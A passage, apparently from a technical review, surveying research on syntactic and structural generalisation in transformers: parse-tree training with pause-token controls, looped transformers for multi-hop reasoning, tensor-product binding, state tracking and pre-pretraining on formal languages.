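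The trees themselves are not stable either. In *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025) trained GPST and two other designs three times each on about 100 million tokens of English. Each design produced noticeably different trees from run to run, even with the same data and settings. GPST's trees were between 16% and 40% similar to trees that always branch left, depending on the run. If a model had learned the grammar of English, its trees should agree much more closely between runs.

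A plain transformer also had the best average on BLiMP, at 76.3%, while the three designs scored between 69.8% and 73.5%. This comparison is slightly unfair to GPST, which predicts from left to right, because the transformer could use words on both sides of a gap. GPST did best on strings of brackets longer than those in training, particularly when matching brackets were far apart. As with Pushdown Layers, the advantage is clearest on artificial languages, where the task is entirely about nesting.

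### Which design works best?

*A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (Zhao, Xve and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 designs that build a vector for each phrase. The designs combine four choices: whether every phrase has exactly two parts, whether the model writes an opening bracket before each phrase, whether the main network or a separate one builds the phrase vectors, and whether the model can still access the words in a finished phrase. For comparison, the researchers trained a plain GPT-2 and one that received trees as text.

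Models trained on plain text scored 64.1% on SyntaxGym, and those trained on parse trees written as text scored 73.1%. The best of the 16 designs reached 82.4%, but four scored well below the plain-text models, at 41% to 52%. All four used a small separate network to build vectors for phrases with any number of parts, which was apparently too hard for it. Adding syntactic structure can therefore lower performance if the network cannot learn to use it.

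The design that did best on grammar, which hid the words of each phrase once the phrase was finished, did poorly on other tasks. It scored 16.0 on summarising news articles, where the score measures overlap with a human summary. The model trained on plain text scored 18.8, and the one trained on trees written as text scored 20.9, the highest of all the models. It also did best in a test of dialogue. However, the tree models received a parse of the article or conversation as well as its words, so the trees-as-text model's advantage may come partly from the parser.

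Their sequences were also longer. Each extra token gives a transformer another position at which to compute before it produces the next word, which may help regardless of what the token means. None of Zhao's comparisons separates the effect of the extra tokens from the effect of the trees.

### Pause tokens as a control

*A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) makes that separation with pause tokens. A pause token is always the same and carries no information about the sentence, but the network can learn to use its position for extra computation. In the table, a dot stands for a pause token.

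| Format | "Cats chase mice" | Approximate length, relative to plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Cats chase mice | 1 |
| Tree | (S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S) | 2.4 |
| Tree with doubled closing brackets | (S Cats (VP chase mice VP) VP) S) S) | 3.2 |
| Shuffled tree | (S VP) Cats (VP chase S) mice | 2.4 |
| One pause | Cats · chase · mice | 2 |
| Two pauses | Cats · · chase · · mice | 3 |

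Besides the pause models, the study compares 12 configurations, one with plain text and 11 with brackets. Six bracketed variants use standard attention and differ in how they write the tree: they keep all the brackets, drop the opening ones, double, triple or merge the closing ones, or shuffle the brackets. The other five use compose-and-stack attention, looser versions of it, or a mixture of attention types. Wang and colleagues trained all 12 on BBC News articles at 100 million parameters, and eight of them also at 500 million. The table gives the main results in percent.

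| Format | BLiMP, 100M | BLiMP, 500M | SyntaxGym, 100M | SyntaxGym, 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 70.8 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 80.9 |
| One pause | 70.9 | 70.9 | 75.1 | 79.0 |
| Two pauses | 72.6 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| Tree | 81.0 | 82.8 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| Tree with doubled closing brackets | 81.5 | 83.7 | 79.5 | 80.7 |
| Compose-and-stack attention | 83.3 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 79.6 |

Extra computation does not explain why trees improve BLiMP scores, because pauses add very little. At 500 million parameters, the tree format scores 10.45 points higher than plain text, and the version with doubled brackets scores 11.41 points higher. Each also scores more than 11 points higher than the pause model of similar length.

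The result is weaker on SyntaxGym. At 100 million parameters, one pause per word gives nearly half of the tree format's gain over plain text, and two pauses give about three-quarters of the gain from doubled brackets. At 500 million parameters, doubled brackets do no better than plain text.

The 100-million-parameter model trained on shuffled trees scored 67.8% on BLiMP, three points below the one trained on plain text. This control is less useful than the pauses because the low score may reflect an unfamiliar test format. Wang and colleagues tested the model on sentences without brackets, but its training data always included them.

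Models with compose-and-stack attention did about as well on grammar as those using the simple formats, but they wrote worse summaries, scoring 20.7 at 500 million parameters against 23.6 for the tree format. Compose-and-stack attention also needs special software to run efficiently. For the largest experiment, the researchers therefore kept standard attention and trained five 1-billion-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text, not counting brackets and pauses.

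| Format | Average of 11 general tasks | BLiMP | SyntaxGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 53.20 | 79.65 | 88.01 |
| One pause | 55.17 | 80.83 | 86.54 |
| Two pauses | 55.80 | 80.36 | 86.59 |
| Tree | 53.56 | 81.79 | 89.95 |
| Tree with doubled closing brackets | 55.88 | 80.98 | 89.00 |

The general tasks are multiple-choice tests of subjects such as science, common sense and reading. Doubled brackets scored 2.68 points higher than plain text, but two pauses scored almost as high (55.80, against 55.88 for doubled brackets). These two models differed by more than chance would explain on only two of the 11 tasks, and each scored higher on one. Without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the pause model scores slightly higher overall. Extra computation without any grammar is therefore enough to produce nearly all of the gain on general tasks.

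The simple tree format did best on grammar, beating plain text by 2.14 points on BLiMP and 1.94 on SyntaxGym. It beat one pause per word by 3.4 points on SyntaxGym but by just under one point on BLiMP. It barely beat plain text on the general tasks, so neither tree format was best at everything.

Leads this small could be partly luck, since the study pretrained each of these models only once. Across Sartran's 100 runs, SyntaxGym scores had a standard deviation of about two points, and Wang's own results varied much more. In an earlier set of runs, which used 500-million-parameter models and a version of the BBC corpus with many duplicate articles, the tree format scored 63.1% on SyntaxGym, eight points below plain text. In the main experiment it scored 83.4%. The corpus and training settings both changed, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

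### Help from the parser

The tree models also get help from a parser, which the plain models lack. The parser proposes up to 300 trees for each BLiMP sentence and parses every question and answer in the general tasks. It learned from sentences that linguists had annotated by hand. If it assigns an odd tree to an ungrammatical sentence, the sentence's probability may fall because of what the parser learned rather than what the language model learned. On SyntaxGym, the tree models have to find their own trees, and the tree format still led plain text by almost 12 points at 100 million parameters. The parser therefore cannot explain all of the tree format's advantage on grammar.

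A parser must also process the entire training corpus, and its mistakes become part of the training data. Wang and colleagues did not measure the effect of these mistakes. They also tested only English, as did the four earlier papers on Transformer Grammars, Pushdown Layers, Tree-Planted Transformers and GiLT. Many languages have no parser of comparable quality, which limits the method's use in languages with little text, where more efficient learning would be most valuable.

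Neither BLiMP nor SyntaxGym measures depth generalisation. SyntaxGym tests centre embedding with sentences like "The painting that the artist painted deteriorated". At 1 billion parameters, both tree models scored 100% on these, but so did the model with one pause per word, and the plain-text model scored 94.7%. Sentences this shallow also occur in ordinary training text. Nobody has tested these models on English sentences more deeply nested than any in their training data, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could match AM-Parser on deep centre embedding.

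### More text or larger models?

On BLiMP, the lead of models trained on trees over those trained on plain text fell from more than ten points at 500 million parameters to about two at 1 billion. This is weak evidence that larger models need trees less, because model size was the smallest of the changes. The number of parameters doubled, while the amount of distinct text grew more than a hundredfold, from 0.8 billion tokens to about 100 billion. The researchers also switched from news to educational web pages and used a different tokeniser.

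The lead on BLiMP shrank partly because the structured formats did worse. Plain text gained 7.3 points, while the tree format lost one point and doubled brackets lost 2.7, possibly because the parser had learned from news and made more mistakes on web pages. On SyntaxGym, the tree format's lead barely changed, from 2.6 points at 500 million parameters to 1.9 at 1 billion.

Other experiments suggest that the benefit of structure depends more on the amount of training text than on the size of the model. The small GPST gained 6.8 points over GPT-2 on the Wikipedia corpus and nothing on the much larger web corpus, with the same number of parameters. On the web corpus, the larger GPST had the bigger lead. If size made structure unnecessary, its lead should have been smaller, though the scores are noisy.

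GiLT's advantage also shrank when it started from a pretrained model. Huang and colleagues added the graphs to a medium-sized GPT-2 and continued training on newspaper text. Training on the same text without the graphs raised GPT-2's SyntaxGym score from 79.4% to 84.6%. The graphs added only another 0.9 points on SyntaxGym and 0.1 points on BLiMP.

Training on parse trees probably lets a model learn common grammatical patterns from less text. In an experiment with parsed Wikipedia articles, Murty and colleagues trained a model with Pushdown Layers on 10 million tokens. A plain transformer needed more than 40 million to beat its score on SyntaxGym. A plain model can learn many of the same patterns from enough text, so the advantage of trees would shrink with more training data even if model size had no effect.

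We don't know whether training on more text would eliminate the remaining lead. Even the best 1-billion-parameter model scores well below individual human raters on BLiMP, so the scores could diverge again. Separating the effect of model size from that of the amount of text would require training models of several sizes on the same parsed text, and models of one size on different amounts of it, with several seeds for each.

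## Changing how layers and attention work

Other remedies change how the network computes, without using parse trees. The best-studied is looping, which runs the same layers several times. It helps when a transformer has learned two facts but cannot combine them.

### Why two known facts may not connect

To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" without chain of thought, a transformer has to retrieve two facts in one pass through its layers. Early layers find the performer, John Lennon, and later layers have to find his spouse, Yoko Ono. Researchers call each retrieval a hop and Lennon the bridge. But the network may have stored the second fact only in its early layers, which have already run by the time it finds Lennon. If that fact only ever appeared by itself in training, training put no pressure on the network to store another copy in its later layers.

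Ordinary transformers can also retrieve facts very late in their layers. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, trained networks to memorise invented biographies and tested how well a simple decoder could read the facts from the vectors at each depth. In ordinary networks with 44 or 88 layers, the decoder reached half of its final score only 81% to 88% of the way through the layers, which leaves few layers for using one fact to retrieve another.

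A looped transformer applies one block of layers f again and again:

h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾), for r = 0, …, R − 1,

where h⁽⁰⁾ contains the input vectors and R is the number of loops. Four layers looped twice perform as many steps as eight separate layers, but both loops have access to the same stored facts. The first loop can find Lennon and the second can find Ono, wherever in the block the network has stored her. When Massoli and colleagues ran an 11-layer block four or eight times, the decoder reached half of its final score after 23% to 65% of the total depth, depending on the number of facts.

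### Combining facts for the first time

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested whether looping lets a network combine facts it has only seen separately. They generated 40,000 random facts linking 2,000 entities through 200 relations. Training included every fact on its own and 273,600 two-hop questions, but 5% of the facts were not used in any of the questions. The hardest test had nearly 2,000 questions that each combined two of these unused facts.

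A four-layer transformer without looping failed this test completely. An eight-layer transformer, used as a control because it matches the compute of four layers looped twice, also failed completely, however long it trained. With two loops, the four-layer network learned to answer such questions after about 7,000 passes through the training data. With four loops, it needed about 2,000 passes and less total training time, although each pass took longer.

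The looped networks learned in three stages. They first memorised the training questions, then answered new questions about facts they had already seen in combinations, and only much later answered questions about facts they had not seen combined. This delayed generalisation is known as grokking.

Kohli and colleagues tracked these stages inside the networks by applying the output layer to the intermediate vectors. In the first stage, a looped network gave correct answers without reliably finding the bridge. By the third stage, it found the bridge and then the answer, even for unused facts. The eight-layer control also found the bridge between unused facts, but only around its seventh layer, which was too late for the second hop.

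### When the bridge is there but unusable

Plain looping did much worse in a harder test. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used two separate sets of 500 entities with the same 50 relations. The training data included all 10,000 facts, but its two-hop questions came only from the first set. After 3,000 training passes, a transformer with two loops scored 71.1% on new questions about the first set and 8.3% on questions about the second.

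The two results are compatible. Kohli and colleagues held back a few facts about entities that appeared in many combinations, while Fu and colleagues held back every combination for half of the entities. Fu's networks also saw about two training questions per fact in the first set, while Kohli's saw about seven. How much each difference matters cannot be determined from this comparison.

After the first loop, Fu and colleagues could read the correct bridge entity from the network's vector with a probability of almost 100% on both sets, so a missing entity was not the problem. But this vector pointed in a different direction from the one that represents the same entity in the input. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.33 for the first set and 0.27 for the second. The second loop had learned to look up facts from clean input vectors, but it received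 this different vector instead.

Fu and colleagues tested this explanation without retraining the network. Between the loops, they mixed the vector at the bridge position with the input vector of the entity it most strongly indicated. Mixing them in roughly equal proportions raised accuracy on both sets to nearly 100%. The network had therefore already stored the facts and could combine them.

Their design, DiscoLoop, builds this correction into the network. After each loop except the last, it calculates the probability of every token, averages the tokens' input vectors, weighted by these probabilities, and adds the result to the network's own vectors. This is a little like writing down an intermediate answer and rereading it, but without producing text. DiscoLoop was nearly perfect on both sets. When Fu and colleagues rewrote the facts in simple English, it scored around 95% on the second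 set, while plain looping failed there.

### Longer chains

Looping can also extend a rule to greater depth, because researchers can run more loops after training than during it. To test this, Kohli and colleagues trained a network on progressively longer chains, using 200 entities and 10 relations, and added the next length once accuracy on the current one reached 95%.

In the first experiments by Kohli and colleagues, networks trained on chains of up to 40 hops did well on chains of 80, but they were using a shortcut. Many entities in the data could lead to the same one, so after enough hops the starting point hardly mattered and the last few relations nearly determined the answer. The researchers then made every relation one-to-one, so that no relation led from two different entities to the same one, and the network had to follow the whole chain.

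Extrapolation was more modest on the corrected data. A network trained with six loops learned chains of up to 13 hops and handled 17 when given more loops. One trained with eight loops learned up to 16 hops and reached 24 with more loops. Networks trained with four loops or fewer gained nothing from extra ones. Ordinary transformers with up to 24 layers did not extrapolate.

Networks trained with more loops did better partly because they had learned longer chains. When all the networks trained on at most 12 hops, the six-loop network reached 14 hops and the eight-loop network reached 19, as did a network whose number of loops varied at random between two and eight during training. Without the 12-hop limit, this variable network learned chains of up to 22 hops and extrapolated further than any of the others.

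Massoli and colleagues compared training with fixed and variable numbers of loops more closely, using three new runs of each. After both kinds of network had learned chains of 13 hops, the variable ones needed at most one loop fewer on short chains and up to one more on the longest. Varying the number of loops may therefore help mainly by letting a network learn longer chains.

Massoli and colleagues also checked that the networks follow the chain. The bridge entities became readable in the right order, and replacing one inside the network changed the later entities and the final answer. When the replacement came from a chain that reached the same entity by another route, the answer stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases.

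The results depend on the network's initial weights. Kohli and colleagues trained a five-loop network from five seeds with standard random weights. Four runs could solve longer chains with extra loops, but three of these got worse as the loops continued. The fifth run gained nothing from extra loops. Results were more consistent when each block initially passed its input through unchanged, as in the main experiments, but that evidence comes from only two seeds for a fixed number of loops and three for a variable number.

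### Why extra loops can do harm

A looped network that has found the right answer may lose it if it keeps looping, a problem researchers call overthinking. Kohli and colleagues measured how far the correct answer's score was above that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. This lead rose to a peak and then shrank in every network they examined, though more slowly in the variable network. The peak was lower for longer chains, so extra loops could more easily overturn the answer.

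Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, derive this effect mathematically for a simplified network. Its task is to decide which points in a graph are connected by some path. After t loops, its output is

Hₜ = E + γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2) (P^(3ᵗ) − E).

P passes information from each point to its neighbours, and each loop triples the number of such steps. E treats every pair of points alike, so it contains no information about the graph. Training affects the output only through a single number, γ.

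If γ were exactly 1, extra loops would only carry information further. Training uses a fixed number of loops, and by the last one information has not fully spread even through the training graphs, so the network reduces its average error by moving slightly towards E. This makes γ a little less than 1, which has little effect during training but a rapidly growing one when more loops are run. If the part of the output that depends on the graph keeps 99% of its strength after three loops, it keeps about 75% after six, 43% after seven and 8% after eight. Eventually E dominates, and the network treats all points as connected.

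Only a limited range of loop counts is therefore useful. Yang and colleagues trained a network with three loops on graphs made of eight separate four-point chains, then tested it on two separate 16-point chains. Its results were perfect with six loops, but it missed connections with fewer and predicted false ones with more. Training with more loops widens the useful range. The proof covers a network without softmax or feed-forward layers, so too many loops may harm performance in Kohli's experiments for other reasons.

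One practical answer is to use the network's output to determine when to stop looping. Kohli and colleagues stopped once the output was both confident and nearly unchanged from the previous loop, which worked reliably for the variable network on all three seeds. Waiting only for the output to stop changing often ended the loops too early.

A good stopping rule does not help if the chain has already failed. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained small networks of Kohli's design on chains of up to 11 hops and tested them on longer ones. The network finds the entities one after another, storing each at the position of the relation that leads to it, and it needs a recently computed vector for the next hop. After a few more loops, they could still read one early entity correctly in 96.9% of cases, but the average probability of the correct next entity had fallen from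 0.65 to 0.04. Adding a fixed correction to the vector raised it to 0.70. As in Fu's experiment, the network held the right entity in a form that the next step could not use.

The networks also seldom correct their errors. If each hop has a probability h of going wrong and no error is corrected, the chance of getting K hops right is (1 − h)ᴷ. With a 3% error rate per hop, 72% of 11-hop chains would be correct, but only 40% of 30-hop chains. In Liang's networks, the vectors became less reliable further along the chain, so accuracy can fall faster than this.

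Liang and colleagues tried six versions of the chain task, and Kohli's design extrapolated in only three. Another looped design, which receives the input again at every loop and matches the number of loops to the input's length, succeeded in all six. The two designs also differ in several other ways, so the comparison does not show which change helped.

Some successes did not require all the intended steps. In one task, the network repeatedly multiplied a number by the next input, added 1 and kept the remainder after division by M. If M is 50, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders, so much of the earlier calculation no longer matters. Both designs extrapolated more often when M allowed different earlier results to become the same in this way than when M was prime, which mostly prevents it. They often gave correct answers even when Liang and colleagues could find little trace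 of the early intermediate results. Tests of depth generalisation therefore need tasks in which every step affects the answer.

### Looped language models

Looping adds computation without adding parameters, so it does not increase the number of facts a model can store. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that small networks stored about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter with or without looping. A looped model with half as many distinct layers as an unlooped one can therefore store fewer facts.

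In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in language models trained on 250 billion tokens. They compared a 24-layer baseline with a billion parameters to a looped model that runs 12 layers twice, which takes the same amount of computation. The looped model had higher average accuracy on mathematical word problems (34.3% against 29.3%) but was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40. In general, looped models came closer to the baseline on reasoning than on tasks that depend on memorised facts.

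The gain in mathematics was not consistent. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Looped Transformers*, compare all four of Saunshi's looped models with the 24-layer baseline:

| Distinct layers | Loops | Difference in mathematics, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | +5.0 |
| 8 | 3 | −0.9 |
| 6 | 4 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | −4.5 |

All four beat an unlooped model with the same number of distinct layers. Looping therefore improves performance for a fixed number of parameters, but it is not clearly better than using separate layers when the model can have more parameters. Saunshi and colleagues also trained an unlooped model with a penalty that made its layers more similar. This gave some of looping's benefit for reasoning without worsening perplexity.

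Extra loops soon bring smaller gains in ordinary language tasks. Le and colleagues cite results for Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter looped model, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to short descriptions. Its accuracy rose from 58.5% with eight loops to 64.7% with 16, but only to 65.2% with 32. Going from 16 to 32 loops also nearly halved its text generation speed.

DiscoLoop's advantage was also much smaller on real text. Fu and colleagues trained one 440-million-parameter model of each design on 20 billion tokens. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5% on seven general benchmarks and plain looping averaged 49.3%, a difference that might disappear if training were repeated. Neither these benchmarks nor Saunshi's test particular combinations of facts withheld from training, so they do not show whether the gains on artificial chains carry over to language.

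### Binding values to roles

Looping does not specify how a network represents the parts of a structure. Adding the vectors for 2, 1 and 7 gives the same result as adding those for 7, 1 and 2, so the order is lost. A tensor-product representation, which *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) traces to Paul Smolensky's 1990 work, preserves the order by pairing each value, or filler, with a role. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses the roles "first", "second" and "third" in its example.

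For an object with several attributes, the representation is

O = Σⱼ rⱼ ⊗ fⱼ,

where rⱼ is the vector for a role, fⱼ is the vector for its filler, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. Suppose the role of colour is (1, 0) and the role of shape is (0, 1). A red square then becomes a table with the vector for "red" in its first row and the vector for "square" in its second. Multiplying the table by the colour role returns "red", whatever the shape.

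Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, build search, extraction and binding into attention. For example, their layer can search for the yellow object, extract its shape and bind that shape to a role in a new object. In the main test, the network received two objects and an instruction to copy one attribute from the second to the first. A blue square and a red circle, with the instruction "colour", should give a red square, but training contained no red squares. Over five seeds, one layer of this kind had a lower average error on the unseen combination than one layer of ordinary attention, even when colour and shape affected each other's representation.

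The designers supplied much of the solution, since they encoded the attributes separately in advance and the task closely matches the layer's operations. A network processing a sentence must first work out which word fills which role, as the semantic parsers had to do to identify whether the cat or the mat was eating. The experiment used a single layer and no language, so it shows only that the built-in operations help once the roles are known.

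### Keeping track of a changing state

Some tasks require updating one piece of information many times, such as tracking whether a lamp is on after a series of switches. Recurrent networks do this naturally because they carry a state from token to token, whereas a transformer may learn a different method for each sequence length.

*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in more than 200,000 training runs. The networks had to add a series of numbers and give the remainder after division by m. When m is 2, this task is PARITY, which C-RASP cannot express. The test strings were no longer than those in training, unlike in most tests of PARITY. The table shows how many training examples the networks needed when they saw only the final answer and string lengths varied up to the maximum.

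| Network | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 6 layers | 37 | 549 | Not learned | Not learned |
| LSTM, 1 layer | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| Dense state-space model, 1 layer | 6 | 27 | 38 | 70 |

The dense state-space model multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the current input. For PARITY, a 1 can swap two entries of the state and a 0 can leave them alone, so the same update works for inputs of any length.

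Chain of thought helped the transformer considerably, but it still learned different lengths largely in isolation. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured this with a sharing factor,

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint,

where Nₙ is the number of examples needed to learn length n alone and N_joint is the number needed to learn all lengths together. If examples of one length help with the others, κ is greater than 1. For remainders after division by 5, the transformer with chain of thought had a κ of only 0.28. One network for all lengths needed more than three times as many examples as a separate network for each length, all added together. The networks with high sharing factors were also the ones that generalised to longer strings.

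Recurrent networks have the opposite weakness, because their fixed-size state can hold only so much of the input. An LSTM that output the result after each symbol learned PARITY up to length 30 from two examples. When it had to read the whole string before outputting the intermediate results, it needed about 37,000 examples. It also stopped generalising to longer strings, because it had to store the input as well as update its state. Mamba, a more widely used state-space model, shared little more of what it learned between lengths than the transformer did.

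Ebrahimi and colleagues counted a task as learned if any of 15 runs (three learning rates with five seeds each) succeeded. The figures therefore show how little data each design can learn from, but not how reliably it learns.

### Does a design that suits one task harm others?

Recurrent networks are good at tracking a state but weak at recall, so perhaps no single design suits every task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* by tuning the transformer to one task at a time. They replaced its fixed mathematical functions, including the softmax in attention, with adjustable curves. Several networks with different seeds shared the same curves during tuning, so that the curves would suit the task and not just one run. They then fixed the curves and trained new networks from scratch.

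These changes brought large gains on small algorithmic tasks. Networks learned addition and nested arithmetic two to three times as fast, and on some tasks the large differences between random seeds disappeared. They also got better at copying strings longer than those in training, but did not solve this task. For the copying task, Teney and colleagues had tuned the curves on strings of up to 15 symbols, while the final networks trained on strings of at most 10. The design therefore used some information about strings longer than those in training, though the test strings were longer still.

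Networks with curves tuned for one algorithmic task lost most of their gains when trained on another. Many did worse than a standard transformer, and the benefits carried over mainly between closely related tasks, such as ordinary addition and addition with the digits reversed. Tuning on English text and computer code brought much smaller improvements, but these transferred well between datasets. The standard transformer was apparently already close to a good design for text, but less close to one for algorithms.

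This makes it risky to judge a new architecture by its results on a single artificial task. But the experiments do not prove that improving accuracy on one task must reduce it on another. Teney and colleagues changed only a few functions in very small networks and never tuned a design for several tasks at once, so a design that handles both language and algorithms well may still exist.

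## Pretraining on formal languages and other artificial data

Early training can also give a transformer a preference for structure without changing its design. Researchers first train the network on artificial data, such as strings of brackets, and then on ordinary text. They call the short first phase pre-pretraining.

Training on artificial data before text could help a model learn the same things from less text, or it could lead the model to learn different rules, including some it would not have learned from text alone. Only learning different rules would improve structural or depth generalisation in a model that already has plenty of text. So far, there is much stronger evidence that the model needs less text than that it learns different rules.

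### Replacing text with brackets

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu and colleagues trained each model in three steps:

1. Start with random weights and train the network for a few hundred or a few thousand steps to predict the next symbol in strings from a formal language.
2. Keep the weights but restart the training schedule, which begins with very small adjustments.
3. Train on natural language in the usual way.

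They measured the benefit with a marginal rate of substitution, a term from economics. Suppose a model needs 10,000 steps of ordinary text to reach a certain loss (the average of −log p for the tokens that actually follow, so lower is better). After 500 steps of brackets, the same design needs only 6,000. The brackets have replaced 4,000 steps of text, so the rate is

|10,000 − 6,000| / |0 − 500| = 8.

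Each training step on brackets replaces eight on text, which cuts the total by 35%, from 10,000 steps to 6,500. Training on brackets first reduces the total whenever each bracket step replaces more than one text step.

Which formal language should work best? Earlier work had looked for the answer in Chomsky's ranking of grammars, but transformers cannot reliably learn some of the languages that rank highly there. Hu and colleagues predicted that the best language would have hierarchical structure, as sentences do, and would also have a C-RASP program, so that transformers could extend it to longer strings. They compared four languages:

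- **1-Dyck** (one type of bracket) meets both conditions.
- **k-Shuffle Dyck** (64 types, whose pairs may cross) also meets both.
- **k-Dyck** (64 types, properly nested) is hierarchical but has no C-RASP program.
- **The copy language**, in which the second half of each string repeats the first, as in "123123", meets neither.

The models had 160 million parameters and were trained on about 665 million tokens of web text. For each language, the table shows the results for the best of four first-phase lengths. The controls had a first phase of 500 steps.

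| First phase | Loss on text | Steps of text replaced per step | BLiMP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | – | 71.0 |
| 1-Dyck | 3.760 | 3.01 | 71.7 |
| k-Dyck | 3.743 | 3.57 | 71.9 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 3.741 | 7.15 | 71.8 |
| Copy language | 3.792 | −0.25 | 71.4 |
| Other web text | 3.754 | 6.65 | 71.0 |
| Random binary strings | 3.810 | −6.60 | 71.2 |
| Random whole numbers | 3.798 | −5.97 | 71.2 |

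Pretraining on random strings made the models worse, so the benefit depends on the data used in the first phase. Hu and colleagues also generated imitations of k-Shuffle Dyck that kept its frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples, but whose brackets did not have to match. Closer imitations helped more, but all of them helped less than the real language. Bracket matching therefore contributes something beyond these frequencies.

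The results support the idea that hierarchy matters, but the case for C-RASP is weaker. k-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck led to almost the same loss, and each replaced about 3,570 steps of text. The rate for k-Shuffle Dyck is twice as high because it needed 500 steps, while k-Dyck needed 1,000. 1-Dyck, which meets both conditions, did worse than k-Dyck, which meets only one. Having just two symbols may have put 1-Dyck at a disadvantage.

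The web-text control also casts doubt on the headline figures. A first phase of 500 steps on other web text replaced about 3,300 later steps, far more than 500 extra steps of similar text should replace. Brackets did only slightly better by this measure. Much of the saving may therefore come from splitting training into two phases, each with its own schedule.

Hu and colleagues tried first phases of 500 to 4,000 steps on formal languages. For each helpful language, the loss fell and then rose as the first phase got longer. The first phase has to stop before the network becomes too specialised, and finding the right length takes a lot of compute because every attempt requires training a language model.

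The saving held in a larger experiment. A model with 1 billion parameters was trained on 1.63 billion tokens of text. A model of the same design that first trained briefly on k-Shuffle Dyck reached the same loss with 1.10 billion tokens in total, or 33% fewer. But a common guideline is about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 20 billion for a model this size, so both models were still early in training, when a head start helps most.

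It is unclear whether the models also learned a different grammar. At 160 million parameters, the best formal language raised the BLiMP score by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point spread among models without a first phase. Random strings raised the score by 0.2 points, and scores on some individual BLiMP tests fell after training on brackets. The billion-parameter model also did better on BLiMP with a first phase, but BLiMP does not measure structural or depth generalisation.

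The gain was clearer when the models had to repeat a list of words from earlier in a passage. k-Shuffle Dyck lowered the loss on this test by 0.096, more than twice the improvement on ordinary text. This makes sense because closing a bracket also requires looking back for an earlier symbol.

### Copying, sorting and removing duplicates

Brackets are one example of procedural data, which simple programs can generate in unlimited amounts. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared many kinds. Some tasks transform a sequence, for instance by reversing it, sorting it or removing duplicates. Others involve brackets, a simulated stack of items, or a cellular automaton (a row of zeros and ones in which each cell's next value depends on the current values of that cell and its two neighbours).

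They trained tiny two-layer transformers on one kind of data and then on a test task, with ten seeds for each combination. Different data helped with different skills. Pretraining on nested brackets raised accuracy from about 10% to 98% on a recall task, in which the model saw 30 pairs of markers and values and had to give the value for one marker. Pretraining on the automaton's output worked best for addition with the digits reversed, where the model can work out each carry before it needs it.

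When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols within each sequence, the benefit disappeared. Shuffling preserves how often each symbol appears but destroys the rule, so the benefit must have come from the rule. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer. This shuffling keeps the weights' overall size the same, so the first phase does more than improve that size.

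The skills can interfere with each other, as this table of percentage accuracies shows. Each transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Some models kept only one of these parts from the first phase.

| What the model kept from the first phase | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
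| Everything, after removing duplicates | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Attention only, after removing duplicates | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
| Everything, after the automaton | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Attention from removing duplicates, feed-forward parts from the automaton | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

Learning to remove duplicates made reversed addition much worse, though it helped with sorting. Combining parts of two networks gave good results on all four tasks. But the test problems had the same form and length as the training problems, so these gains show faster or better learning, not generalisation to longer inputs.

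Jiang and colleagues then tested procedural pretraining with real data. After a first phase of 2.1 million procedural tokens, a small GPT-2-style model needed only 55% as much web text to reach the same loss as a model trained without that phase. The figure was 67% for computer code and, after 10.4 million procedural tokens, 86% for mathematics problems. Procedural pretraining still helped in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and with up to 10.5 billion tokens of ordinary data.

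These savings are probably close to the best case. The researchers used the three kinds of data that had done best in an earlier test, and tried several sequence lengths and first-phase lengths. They also compared against models with no first phase, and Hu's web-text control suggests that such a comparison can exaggerate how much of the saving comes from the artificial data.

### Grids that follow hidden rules

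*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a richer kind of artificial data with stronger controls. A neural cellular automaton is a grid in which the same small neural network updates every cell. Each sequence starts with a new network with random weights and a random 12-by-12 grid, where each cell has one of ten states. The network repeatedly updates each cell based on its three-by-three neighbourhood. A program then cuts each grid into two-by-two blocks and writes the blocks out as tokens, one grid after another.

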